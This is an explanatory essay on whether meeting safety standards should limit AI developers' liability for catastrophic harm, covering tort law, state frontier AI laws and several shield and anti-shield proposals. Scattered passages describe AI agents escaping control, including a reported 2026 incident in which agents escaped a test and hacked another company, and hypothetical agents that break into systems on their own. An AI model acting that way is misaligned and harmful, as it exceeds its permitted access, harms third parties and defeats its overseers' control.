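# Whether Standards Compliance Should Limit Developer Liability for Catastrophic AI Harms

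## Liability, safety standards and the kinds of legal shield

A compliance shield is a legal rule that reduces or removes a company's liability for harm if the company met a recognised safety standard. A safety standard here means a written set of safety requirements, issued by a public or private body, that someone can check a developer against. Legislatures have enacted shields for several industries, and some lawmakers, companies and scholars now want one for developers of advanced AI systems. The most disputed question is whether the shield should cover catastrophic harm, for which AI statutes and bills typically set a threshold of 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. How much a shield protects developers depends on the liability they would face without one, which this section describes first.

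### Tort liability and degrees of fault

Tort liability is the duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully harmed. Victims enforce it themselves through civil lawsuits. Damages compensate victims for their losses and also deter harm, because a firm that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to spend money on preventing them. In the United States, judges in each state have developed most of this law case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone already owes a general duty of reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably endanger. This duty applies to AI developers without any new legislation.

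Most accident claims rest on negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person or firm would take. A developer that tests its model for hacking ability but overlooks a well-known way around its safeguards may be negligent. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, short of intending harm. A developer that released the same model without testing it, when every competitor tests, might be grossly negligent. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a serious and unjustified risk, as when executives release the model despite warnings from their own staff that strangers can get working attack code from it. State courts draw these lines in different places, and some hardly separate gross negligence from recklessness. The lines still matter because only conduct well beyond ordinary carelessness normally exposes a defendant to punitive damages, which exceed the victim's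 loss in order to punish or deter.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however much care it took. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they note that courts are reluctant to add new activities and usually decline to apply the rule to dangerous objects once the maker has sold them. Product liability law, which is partly strict and partly closer to negligence, could also apply if a court accepts that an AI system is a "product". Courts had mostly refused to treat stand-alone software as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to go forward.

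### What the victims of an AI catastrophe must prove

Suppose a developer holds a current certificate of compliance with a recognised safety standard. An attacker uses the developer's model to plan and run a cyberattack that destroys pumps, transformers and other equipment worth $10 billion. The attacker then vanishes, and the owners of the equipment sue the developer for negligence.

They have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the damage, that the connection is close enough for the law to recognise, and that the damage is of a kind the law compensates. The last requirement is easy to meet here only because the attack wrecked physical property. If it had shut down the owners' computers for a week instead, most of the $10 billion would be lost revenue, and negligence law in most states does not generally compensate strangers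 for purely financial loss.

Whether a developer breached its duty depends on technical facts inside the company, which plaintiffs can get only by demanding documents during the suit. Judges and juries may struggle with those facts, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many of the experts who could help them have close professional and social ties to the developers.

Factual cause may be even harder to prove. The developer will argue that the attacker could have done the same thing with a rival's model, or without any model. In other cases, the victims may never learn that AI played a part. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that for AI harms in general, people who could in theory sue may not, because it is hard to get proof that an AI system led to the harm.

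The attacker's own crime might also shield the developer, because courts tend to treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of responsibility if the defendant could not have foreseen it. The owners have a good answer, since AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger of serious misuse. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for clearly foreseeable misuse, partly because the judges thought such liability socially undesirable, and that judges also sometimes find ways to limit liability they regard as enormous. Courts in different states could easily decide the same AI case differently. In May 2024, when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, there was little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, and precedent accumulates slowly because parties settle the great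 majority of viable claims.

### What compliance proves under the ordinary rule

The developer's certificate of compliance is relevant to whether the developer breached its duty of care. On this question, US law treats breaking a safety rule quite differently from obeying one. The best-known statement of the difference is in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Courts don't have to follow the Restatement, but they often do.

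Under section 14 of the third Restatement, a defendant that violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Under section 16, compliance with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find the defendant negligent for leaving out precautions that the statute did not require. The second Restatement had the same rule in 1965. It explained that a legislative standard is normally a minimum for the ordinary situations that the legislators had in mind, and that a reasonable person takes further precautions when the situation calls for them.

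*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision, applies similar reasoning to industry custom. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The crews of other tugs in the area had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but these two tugs had no working receivers. Receivers were cheap, but hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time, so the owners could argue that they had been as careful as the rest of their trade. Judge Learned Hand rejected the argument. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair measure of reasonable care, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care is required.

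That case involved only custom, with no statute or written standard. It is relevant to AI because a private standard drafted largely by the companies that will follow it is in substance written custom. A judge who follows Hand will let the developer show the jury its certificate and let the owners reply that the whole industry was behind. Failing to meet such a standard, however, is strong evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly describe compliance with regulation as typically necessary but insufficient for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

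### Six legal effects of compliance

Legislatures can set a different rule in several ways. The case shows how these differ if we also assume that the standard did not require developers to monitor accounts for signs of an intrusion in progress, though monitoring was cheap, several competitors did it, and it would have stopped the attack. The attack then falls within the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a developer has met every requirement of a standard. The table orders the certificate's possible effects by how much they weaken the owners' claims.

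| Effect of compliance | What happens in the $10 billion case | Most the owners can win |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care (the ordinary rule) | The jury weighs the certificate against the missing monitoring | $10 billion, plus punitive damages |
| Bar on punitive damages | The trial is the same, but the jury cannot add a punishment | $10 billion |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court takes the developer to have been careful unless the owners prove otherwise | $10 billion, plus punitive damages |
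| Damages cap, here $1 billion | The owners can win on the ordinary rule but share a fixed sum | $1 billion, or ten cents on the dollar |
| Affirmative defense | The developer proves that it met the standard, and the claim fails despite the missing monitoring | Nothing, if the proof succeeds |
| Full immunity | The judge dismisses the suit at the outset | Nothing |

The ranking depends partly on drafting and partly on the facts. A bar on punitive damages ranks low because a certified developer rarely faces much risk of them, since its compliance already suggests that it was not reckless. The bar would matter if the standard did not cover the attack route and the owners found messages showing that executives knew about the route.

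A rebuttable presumption may give a developer almost no protection. Victims in a negligence suit already carry the burden of proof, so a presumption that disappears once they produce some contrary evidence leaves them about where they started, and the evidence on monitoring would be enough to rebut it. The presumption becomes a serious obstacle when the legislature also prescribes what counts as a rebuttal, as Texas has done for products that comply with mandatory federal safety standards. The injured person must show either that the federal standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information to the government. Under a rule like that, the equipment owners would have to prove one of these two things, and showing that the developer should have monitored accounts would not be enough.

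With an affirmative defense the burden moves to the developer, which must plead and prove that it complied. Ohio enacted one in 2018 for businesses that suffer data breaches while running a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The fight then shifts from whether the defendant was careful to whether it really met the standard, and for AI that could be a long fight. The certificate might cover an earlier version of the model, or the developer might have loosened a safeguard after the audit. If the proof holds, though, the claim is over, which is why the table ranks the defense as stronger than the cap. (A legislature can also write a weaker version that defeats only some kinds of claim.)

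Unlike the other shields, a damages cap is worth more to the defendant the larger the disaster. A $1 billion cap saves a developer nothing if it causes $500 million of damage, but saves it $9 billion in the case above and $99 billion if the attack does ten times as much harm. A cap need not depend on compliance. For example, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up the liability and insurance system for US nuclear power, limits what the industry has to pay after an accident. In practice, a developer's own finances also limit what victims can collect.

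Full immunity differs from a successful affirmative defense mainly in timing. Immunity can end a suit before the parties exchange evidence, in which case neither the plaintiffs nor the public sees the developer's internal documents. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online platforms broad immunity from liability for what their users post, without requiring them to meet a safety standard. Most AI proposals attach conditions. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, would free developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published safety documents and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. A safe harbor is any shield that fully protects those who meet its conditions, so the term covers both conditional immunity and a complete affirmative defense.

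### The EU's presumption of conformity

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies between the developer and the authorities, and is not a shield against liability. It makes placing a system on the European market easier and requires a regulator that doubts the system's compliance to show why.

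Victims' claims for compensation fall under separate law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A product is presumed defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question, but meeting those requirements does not give the manufacturer immunity. Manufacturers have a defense if the law required the feature that made the product defective, but AI developers could seldom use it because voluntary standards do not forbid extra safeguards. The directive protects only individuals, so the owners of industrial equipment in the $10 billion case would have to sue under a member state's ordinary fault rules, and the developer could lose that suit even if it had satisfied every European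 regulator.

### The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have enacted safety laws for the most powerful AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a memo from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in practice, a national compliance standard. The laws apply to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

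A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models and responds to incidents. It must publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The main differences are these:

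| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
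| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The audit requirement is the main new feature of the Illinois law. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), no other US jurisdiction has one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements and assess its internal controls. None of the three states sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each developer writes its own framework and describes how it approaches national standards, international standards and industry best practice. Proof of compliance with these laws would therefore show that a developer had published a plan and followed it, but not that the plan was adequate.

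The three legislatures used the same two-part definition of catastrophic risk. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices. Second, the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

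That last phrase could exclude the $10 billion case, even though the damage is ten times the threshold, because a human attacker planned the operation and used the model as a tool. The event probably falls outside the definition if the attacker directed each stage, but it may fall inside if the attacker set a goal and left the model to work. Any shield or exclusion that used this definition would create the same uncertainty in lawsuits over billions of dollars.

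None of the three laws gives developers a shield. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), preserves all rights and remedies under existing law, and the New York and Illinois laws contain nearly identical clauses. The three laws also give victims no new claim. Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a large developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for a catastrophe. Wharton's *SB 53*, an analysis from the business school's Accountable AI Lab, interprets the California law as a deliberate choice of prevention and transparency over liability, and as a concession to industry after the governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB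 1047, in 2024.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all let a developer satisfy state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. This covers incident reporting in California and New York, and can cover the whole act in Illinois. The developer is then "deemed in compliance" only with the state's own rules, so the provision resembles the European presumption and does not protect the developer from a victim's suit.

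The laws may still affect such suits indirectly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the catastrophic-risk standard a duty of care that courts can evaluate. That seems too strong, because the definition describes the disasters to worry about and leaves the precautions to the developer. The laws are more likely to affect the evidence. A developer that has published an assessment of cyberattack risk will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a cyberattack. A developer that broke its own framework has also violated a state statute. That violation can amount to negligence in itself in New York, raise a presumption of negligence in California, and be prima facie evidence of negligence in Illinois. The victims would still have to persuade a court that these rules apply to a statute that gives them no right to sue, and that the violation let the attacker through.

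## What recent AI proposals offer developers and ask in return

None of the three state laws contains a liability shield, so the debate has been about bills, discussion drafts and published plans. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls ordinary liability the "stick" and immunity a "carrot" that lawmakers can trade for safety measures such as third-party audits and disclosure. The proposals differ widely in how much safety they would require. An Illinois bill offered developers protection from liability for the largest disasters if they published two documents online. A plan by the policy analyst Dean Ball would require a yearly outside audit, and would protect a developer only when somebody else had misused its model. By the autumn of 2026, some members of Congress wanted the opposite of a shield, and the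 US Treasury secretary had rejected a shield outright.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, in February 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets the bill's conditions and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also have come either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

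The shield therefore covers only enormous damage, and ordinary liability law still applies below that threshold. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power company's systems without any human direction. A developer that meets the conditions can owe the full amount in a negligence suit if the damage is $900 million, but owes nothing if it is $1.1 billion. The shield would probably not cover the $10 billion attack described earlier, because a human attacker planned and ran it, so the owners could still sue for negligence. If the attacker had instead used the model to build a biological weapon, the human role would not rule out the shield, because the weapons half of the definition does not require the model to act alone.

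To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, which risk thresholds it uses, how it reduces risks, how it secures unreleased models and how it will monitor deployed ones. The report must summarise the test results and the developer's response to them. The developer may redact both documents to protect security or trade secrets.

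These conditions set no minimum level of safety. A developer could find a serious biological risk, describe a weak response and still meet the conditions, though the victims might then have good evidence of recklessness. No outsider has to check the documents either. The protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use third parties to assess risk, so a developer can comply by stating that it will not. The duty to follow the protocol ends at release, so a developer that promised to monitor its model and stopped a month later would keep its protection unless a court found the decision to stop reckless.

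The bill also gives developers several ways to avoid its own conditions. A developer needs no new documents for a model if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated. A developer that has produced a substantially similar protocol counts as compliant if it also agrees to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. Instead of agreeing to those requirements, it can sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency test its frontier models and release information about evaluations of the public ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU code in 2025, and both had agreed in 2024 to let the federal government test their models. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework would also count, and California's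 SB 53 might well qualify. The shield would therefore have required very little of the leading developers beyond what they were already doing.

Loose drafting could make the European and federal routes even more valuable to developers. A developer that uses either one is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which also contains the exclusion for intentional and reckless harm. It could therefore argue that its agreement alone qualifies it for the shield, even if it caused such harm. A court would probably reject this argument, since it is hard to believe that the sponsor meant to protect reckless developers, but victims would have to spend time and money contesting it. The shield would disappear if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, because the whole act would lapse, and it can protect a developer only where a court applies Illinois law.

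OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it, and Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an overstatement, because the bill does not change liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct, but it fairly describes the position of a merely negligent developer after a qualifying catastrophe. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans, create an incident reporting system and make developers liable if their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

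The legal scholars Munis interviewed were also critical. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with state legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, found it "pretty indefensible" to give near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for such a weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to the exclusion because companies engaged in highly dangerous activities usually have to pay for harm whatever their state of mind, and because intent would be very hard to prove. Her comparison holds only if courts would treat frontier AI like explosives, which is far from settled. But the bill demands little even by the standards of ordinary negligence law, because it would protect a careless developer and perhaps a grossly negligent one.

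According to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 without a recorded vote. Two months later, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires audits and contains no liability shield.

### Dean Ball's private governance plan

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much more demanding exchange. When he published it in April, Ball held fellowships at Fathom, a nonprofit working on AI governance, and at two think tanks. Under the plan, a legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that are technically credible and independent of the industry. Each body writes its own safety and security standards. Joining is voluntary for developers. A developer that joins picks a body, which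 audits it once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licenses, but it has no broad authority to write its own rules.

Ball would give certified developers a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that results from other people's misuse of their models. He compares AI to the telephone network and other platform technologies, whose providers are not liable when a customer uses the service to commit fraud. The rest of the law would still apply, so developers could be sued over workplace accidents, civil rights and consumer protection, and over their own use of their models. If a model escaped from a developer's internal systems and began defrauding strangers, the developer could not invoke the safe harbor.

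On cyberattacks, Ball's plan is nearly the reverse of SB 3444. The $10 billion attack is plainly misuse, so Ball's safe harbor would cover it. The developer was careless in failing to monitor accounts but probably not grossly negligent, in which case the equipment owners would get nothing. If a customer instead gave an agent an innocent task and the agent broke into the same companies on its own initiative, there would be no misuse, so SB 3444 would protect the developer but Ball's plan would not. Both proposals would protect a qualifying developer if a terrorist used its model to make a biological weapon and killed thousands of people. Real incidents may be harder to classify than these. An attacker might set a vague goal that an agent pursues far beyond what the attacker wanted, or an honest customer might carelessly give an agent access to systems it should never have touched.

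A developer loses the safe harbor if its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Its certifier can also withdraw protection if the developer fails to comply with the standards. More unusually, the commission can revoke a certifier's license for negligence, such as ignoring violations, and every developer that the certifier covers then loses protection. Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost and methods, and he intends this rule to keep developers from all choosing the most lenient one. If Companies A and B share a lax certifier that loses its license after B causes a disaster, A loses its safe harbor too, so both have a reason to avoid that certifier.

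Ball admits that the rule is crude. The industry has only a handful of frontier developers, so revoking one license might expose half of them to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that. The plan also doesn't say whether revocation applies to past harm or only to future harm. If it applies only to future harm, Company B keeps its protection for the disaster that led the commission to revoke the certifier's license, unless the victims can prove gross negligence or something worse. If it also applies to past harm, Company A could lose its defense in a pending suit because of mistakes it had nothing to do with.

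Ball prefers the full safe harbor but offers alternatives. The safe harbor could stop at a set amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that limit, a developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The statute would need to name a neutral party to estimate the damage before any trial, because the safe harbor is meant to avoid trials. Alternatively, a rebuttable presumption could replace the safe harbor for harms of every size, though Ball expects that some developers would then not join. With the $500 million limit, his plan would be the opposite of SB 3444 in a second way, because protection would weaken or end as the harm grew, and the owners in the $10 billion case could go to court.

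### California's SB 813 and state safe harbors

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have applied a similar idea at the state level. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes it as shielding developers that comply with third-party standards, even ones not written into law. Under McNerney's spring 2025 version, the state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Developers could then use certification as an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill.

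That version would protect developers in more cases than Ball's plan, because it was not confined to misuse. A certificate would help the developer both in the $10 billion attack and in the case of the agent that acted on its own. The developer would have to show in court only that the model held a certificate when the injury happened, not that the developer had met the standard. This would make lawsuits shorter than under Ohio's data breach defense, where the defendant must prove its own compliance. But victims would depend almost entirely on the quality of the certifier's work.

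Other states have tied legal protection to existing standards instead of new certifiers. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that some offer safe harbors to companies that follow practices like the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards agency. Such provisions can be narrower than they sound. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, gives companies a defense when the state attorney general enforces that law. Victims have no right to sue under it, and the defense does not stop anyone from bringing an ordinary negligence claim.

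### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025, would create a federal safe harbor that covers professional errors more than catastrophes. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behavior and a model card describing its training data, testing and risks. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses. The bill does not require anyone to approve these documents in advance.

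The RISE Act's immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, or harm that results because a developer failed to update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new failure. SB 3444 has no comparable duty after release. The RISE Act would also override conflicting state law, which no state bill can do nationwide. It would not apply to the $10 billion attack, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client.

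### Proposals to make careful developers pay

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and no certificate could reduce that liability. According to the bill's findings, the settled rule for such activities applies regardless of fault, defect or "compliance with industry practice".

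Its definition of catastrophe is broader than the one in SB 3444. It covers 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, $1 billion in property damage within twelve months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no dollar minimum for the disruption. Deaths and injuries from one developer's models count together over twelve months, even across unrelated incidents, so a hundred separate deaths in a year could trigger strict liability. Unlike SB 3444, the bill does not require a weapon or an autonomous crime.

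Victims could demand the full sum from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, including the maker of an earlier model it derives from. That developer could then seek contributions from the others. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or its descendants for five years. Businesses that merely use or resell a model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would not be liable under the act, though other law would still apply to them. Developers could not use contracts to make their customers pay the damages. The act does not require developers to carry insurance.

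Although the model bill was written to maximise liability, it would leave the owners in the $10 billion case with some of their hardest problems. They would no longer need to prove that the missing monitoring was negligent, but they would still have to prove that the AI model caused the damage. The developer could also argue that the attacker's crime was the legally relevant cause, because the bill does not state how courts should treat a criminal's intervention. The bill excludes only developers whose contributions were too remote for any reasonable factfinder to treat as a legal cause.

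In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a federal proposal that would also remove care as a defense. The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act covers harm by AI agents. A press release carried by Targeted News Service presents it as a discussion draft, which means she had released it for comment but not yet introduced it. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, adds that developers would be responsible even if they took reasonable care. Proof that a developer met every relevant standard would therefore not defeat the claim.

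The AI LEAD Act, one of two Senate bills that take a middle course, would apply product liability to AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025. A system that violates an applicable safety rule would count as defective for the risks that the rule addresses, while compliance would only be evidence that the system was not defective (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2025). The blog calls this provision biased. The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability already treats violations and compliance this way, so the provision would mostly write a familiar rule into federal law.

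The other is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that it would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A recognised standard could help a developer show that its limits were reasonable, but standards already serve as evidence in this way in negligence cases.

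### The 2026 federal debate over exemptions

On 21 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Trump administration would not relieve AI companies of liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he found it unacceptable for the labs, or their employees, to warn of a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level event and then ask the government to take away their liability. He argued that this would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another AI company's systems.

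It is much less clear who had asked for an exemption. Bessent claimed that the labs had tried to get a "liability shield" the week before, but he did not name any lab in these remarks. In the days before the interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for labs to slow down and for the government to help make safety standards binding, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for government guardrails. Bessent may have confused these calls for rules with requests for immunity. OpenAI denied needing an exemption, although it had supported SB 3444, a state bill, five months earlier. That support is stronger evidence that a lab wanted a liability shield for catastrophes than anything Bessent cited.

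The administration's alternative is to rely on current liability law. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing law will work better than new rules. She also found that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Few precedents show how courts should divide responsibility between the developer and the business that deploys its model. Stanciuc notes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, yet nobody would be liable under current law. Refusing a shield would therefore leave developers' legal exposure unchanged, and that exposure might be quite low.

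Some members of Congress want to go beyond existing law. Hawley used a hearing on 30 September to call for new AI regulation, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes him as at odds with the White House and much of his own party. In June, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan had already promoted another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to third-party audits, with civil penalties for violations. Supporters of a shield would offer developers protection in return for much the same measures, whereas this draft would make them compulsory.

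A federal law could also affect liability by overriding state law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The override would protect developers more if its wording covered state negligence law, on which most victims would rely, than if it displaced only statutes like SB 53. A separate draft statute by Ball takes the narrower approach. Its findings favor setting uniform national rules for developers and preserving state common law. Congress could thus end the differences among state AI rules without protecting developers from lawsuits.

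### The proposals compared

The last three rows of the table contain no shield. In those cases only a court would examine the developer's conduct, after the harm.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks | Effect on liability | What falls outside the protection | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release, or use an alternative route | No required outside checker | None for critical harms | Intentional or reckless harm; harm below the threshold | Stalled in May 2026 |
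| Ball's plan | Join a private body and meet its standards | A licensed private body, under a public commission | None in tort for misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence; loss of the certificate or of the certifier's license | Published April 2025 |
| California SB 813, spring 2025 version | Get the model certified | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims | Models with no certificate when the injury happens | Introduced 2025 |
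| RISE Act | Publish and update a model card, instructions and guidance | No required outside checker | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, harm from late updates | Introduced June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Obey applicable safety rules | Courts | Violation proves a defect; compliance is only evidence | No shield | Introduced 2025 |
| ARCH Act | No conditions that reduce liability | Courts | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | No shield | Model bill, July 2026 |
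| CLAIM Act | Reasonable care is no defense | Courts | Liability for harm by AI agents | No shield | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

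## The argument for a shield: predictable law and wider use of standards

Supporters of a compliance shield disagree about how much safety to ask for in return, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument. It has four premises:

1. Developers take the wrong amount of care when they cannot tell what a court will require.
2. Expert bodies judge safety better than juries do.
3. Developers need a reward before they will adopt demanding voluntary standards.
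4. Fear of liability can stop valuable activity altogether.

If these four claims are true, a legislature should let an expert body define sufficient care in advance and protect developers that take that care. A supporter doesn't have to accept all four, since someone who trusts juries might still want a shield as a reward for joining a certification scheme.

### Premise 1: an uncertain standard of care distorts behavior

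A developer learns only after an accident what "reasonable care" required of it. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell showed that this uncertainty can lead a firm to take too much care or too little. Scholars still cite their later journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), for this point.

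Suppose a developer is choosing how much to spend on safeguards against an accident that would cost other people $10 billion. The figures below are illustrative, with dollar amounts in millions.

| | Low care | Proper care | Extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Chance of the accident | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Expected harm | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| **Total cost to society** | **34** | **30** | **32** |
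| Chance of liability after an accident, demanding courts | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| **Developer's cost, demanding courts** | **31** | **16** | **14.9** |
| Chance of liability after an accident, proof is hard | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| **Developer's cost, proof is hard** | **13** | **14** | **16.7** |

Proper care is best for society because it has the lowest total of spending and expected harm. But when courts are demanding, a jury has a 30% chance of wrongly finding it negligent. The developer then expects to pay 6 in damages (30% of 20), so proper care costs it 10 + 6 = 16. Extra care costs 14 plus 0.9 in expected damages, for a total of 14.9. The developer therefore chooses extra care, mainly to protect itself from juries, and spends 4 more to prevent 2 of expected harm.

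The last two rows show the opposite mistake. Here victims have trouble proving their claims, so the developer will probably escape liability whatever it does. Low care is therefore the cheapest choice for the developer, even though it saves only 6 on safeguards and adds 10 to expected harm.

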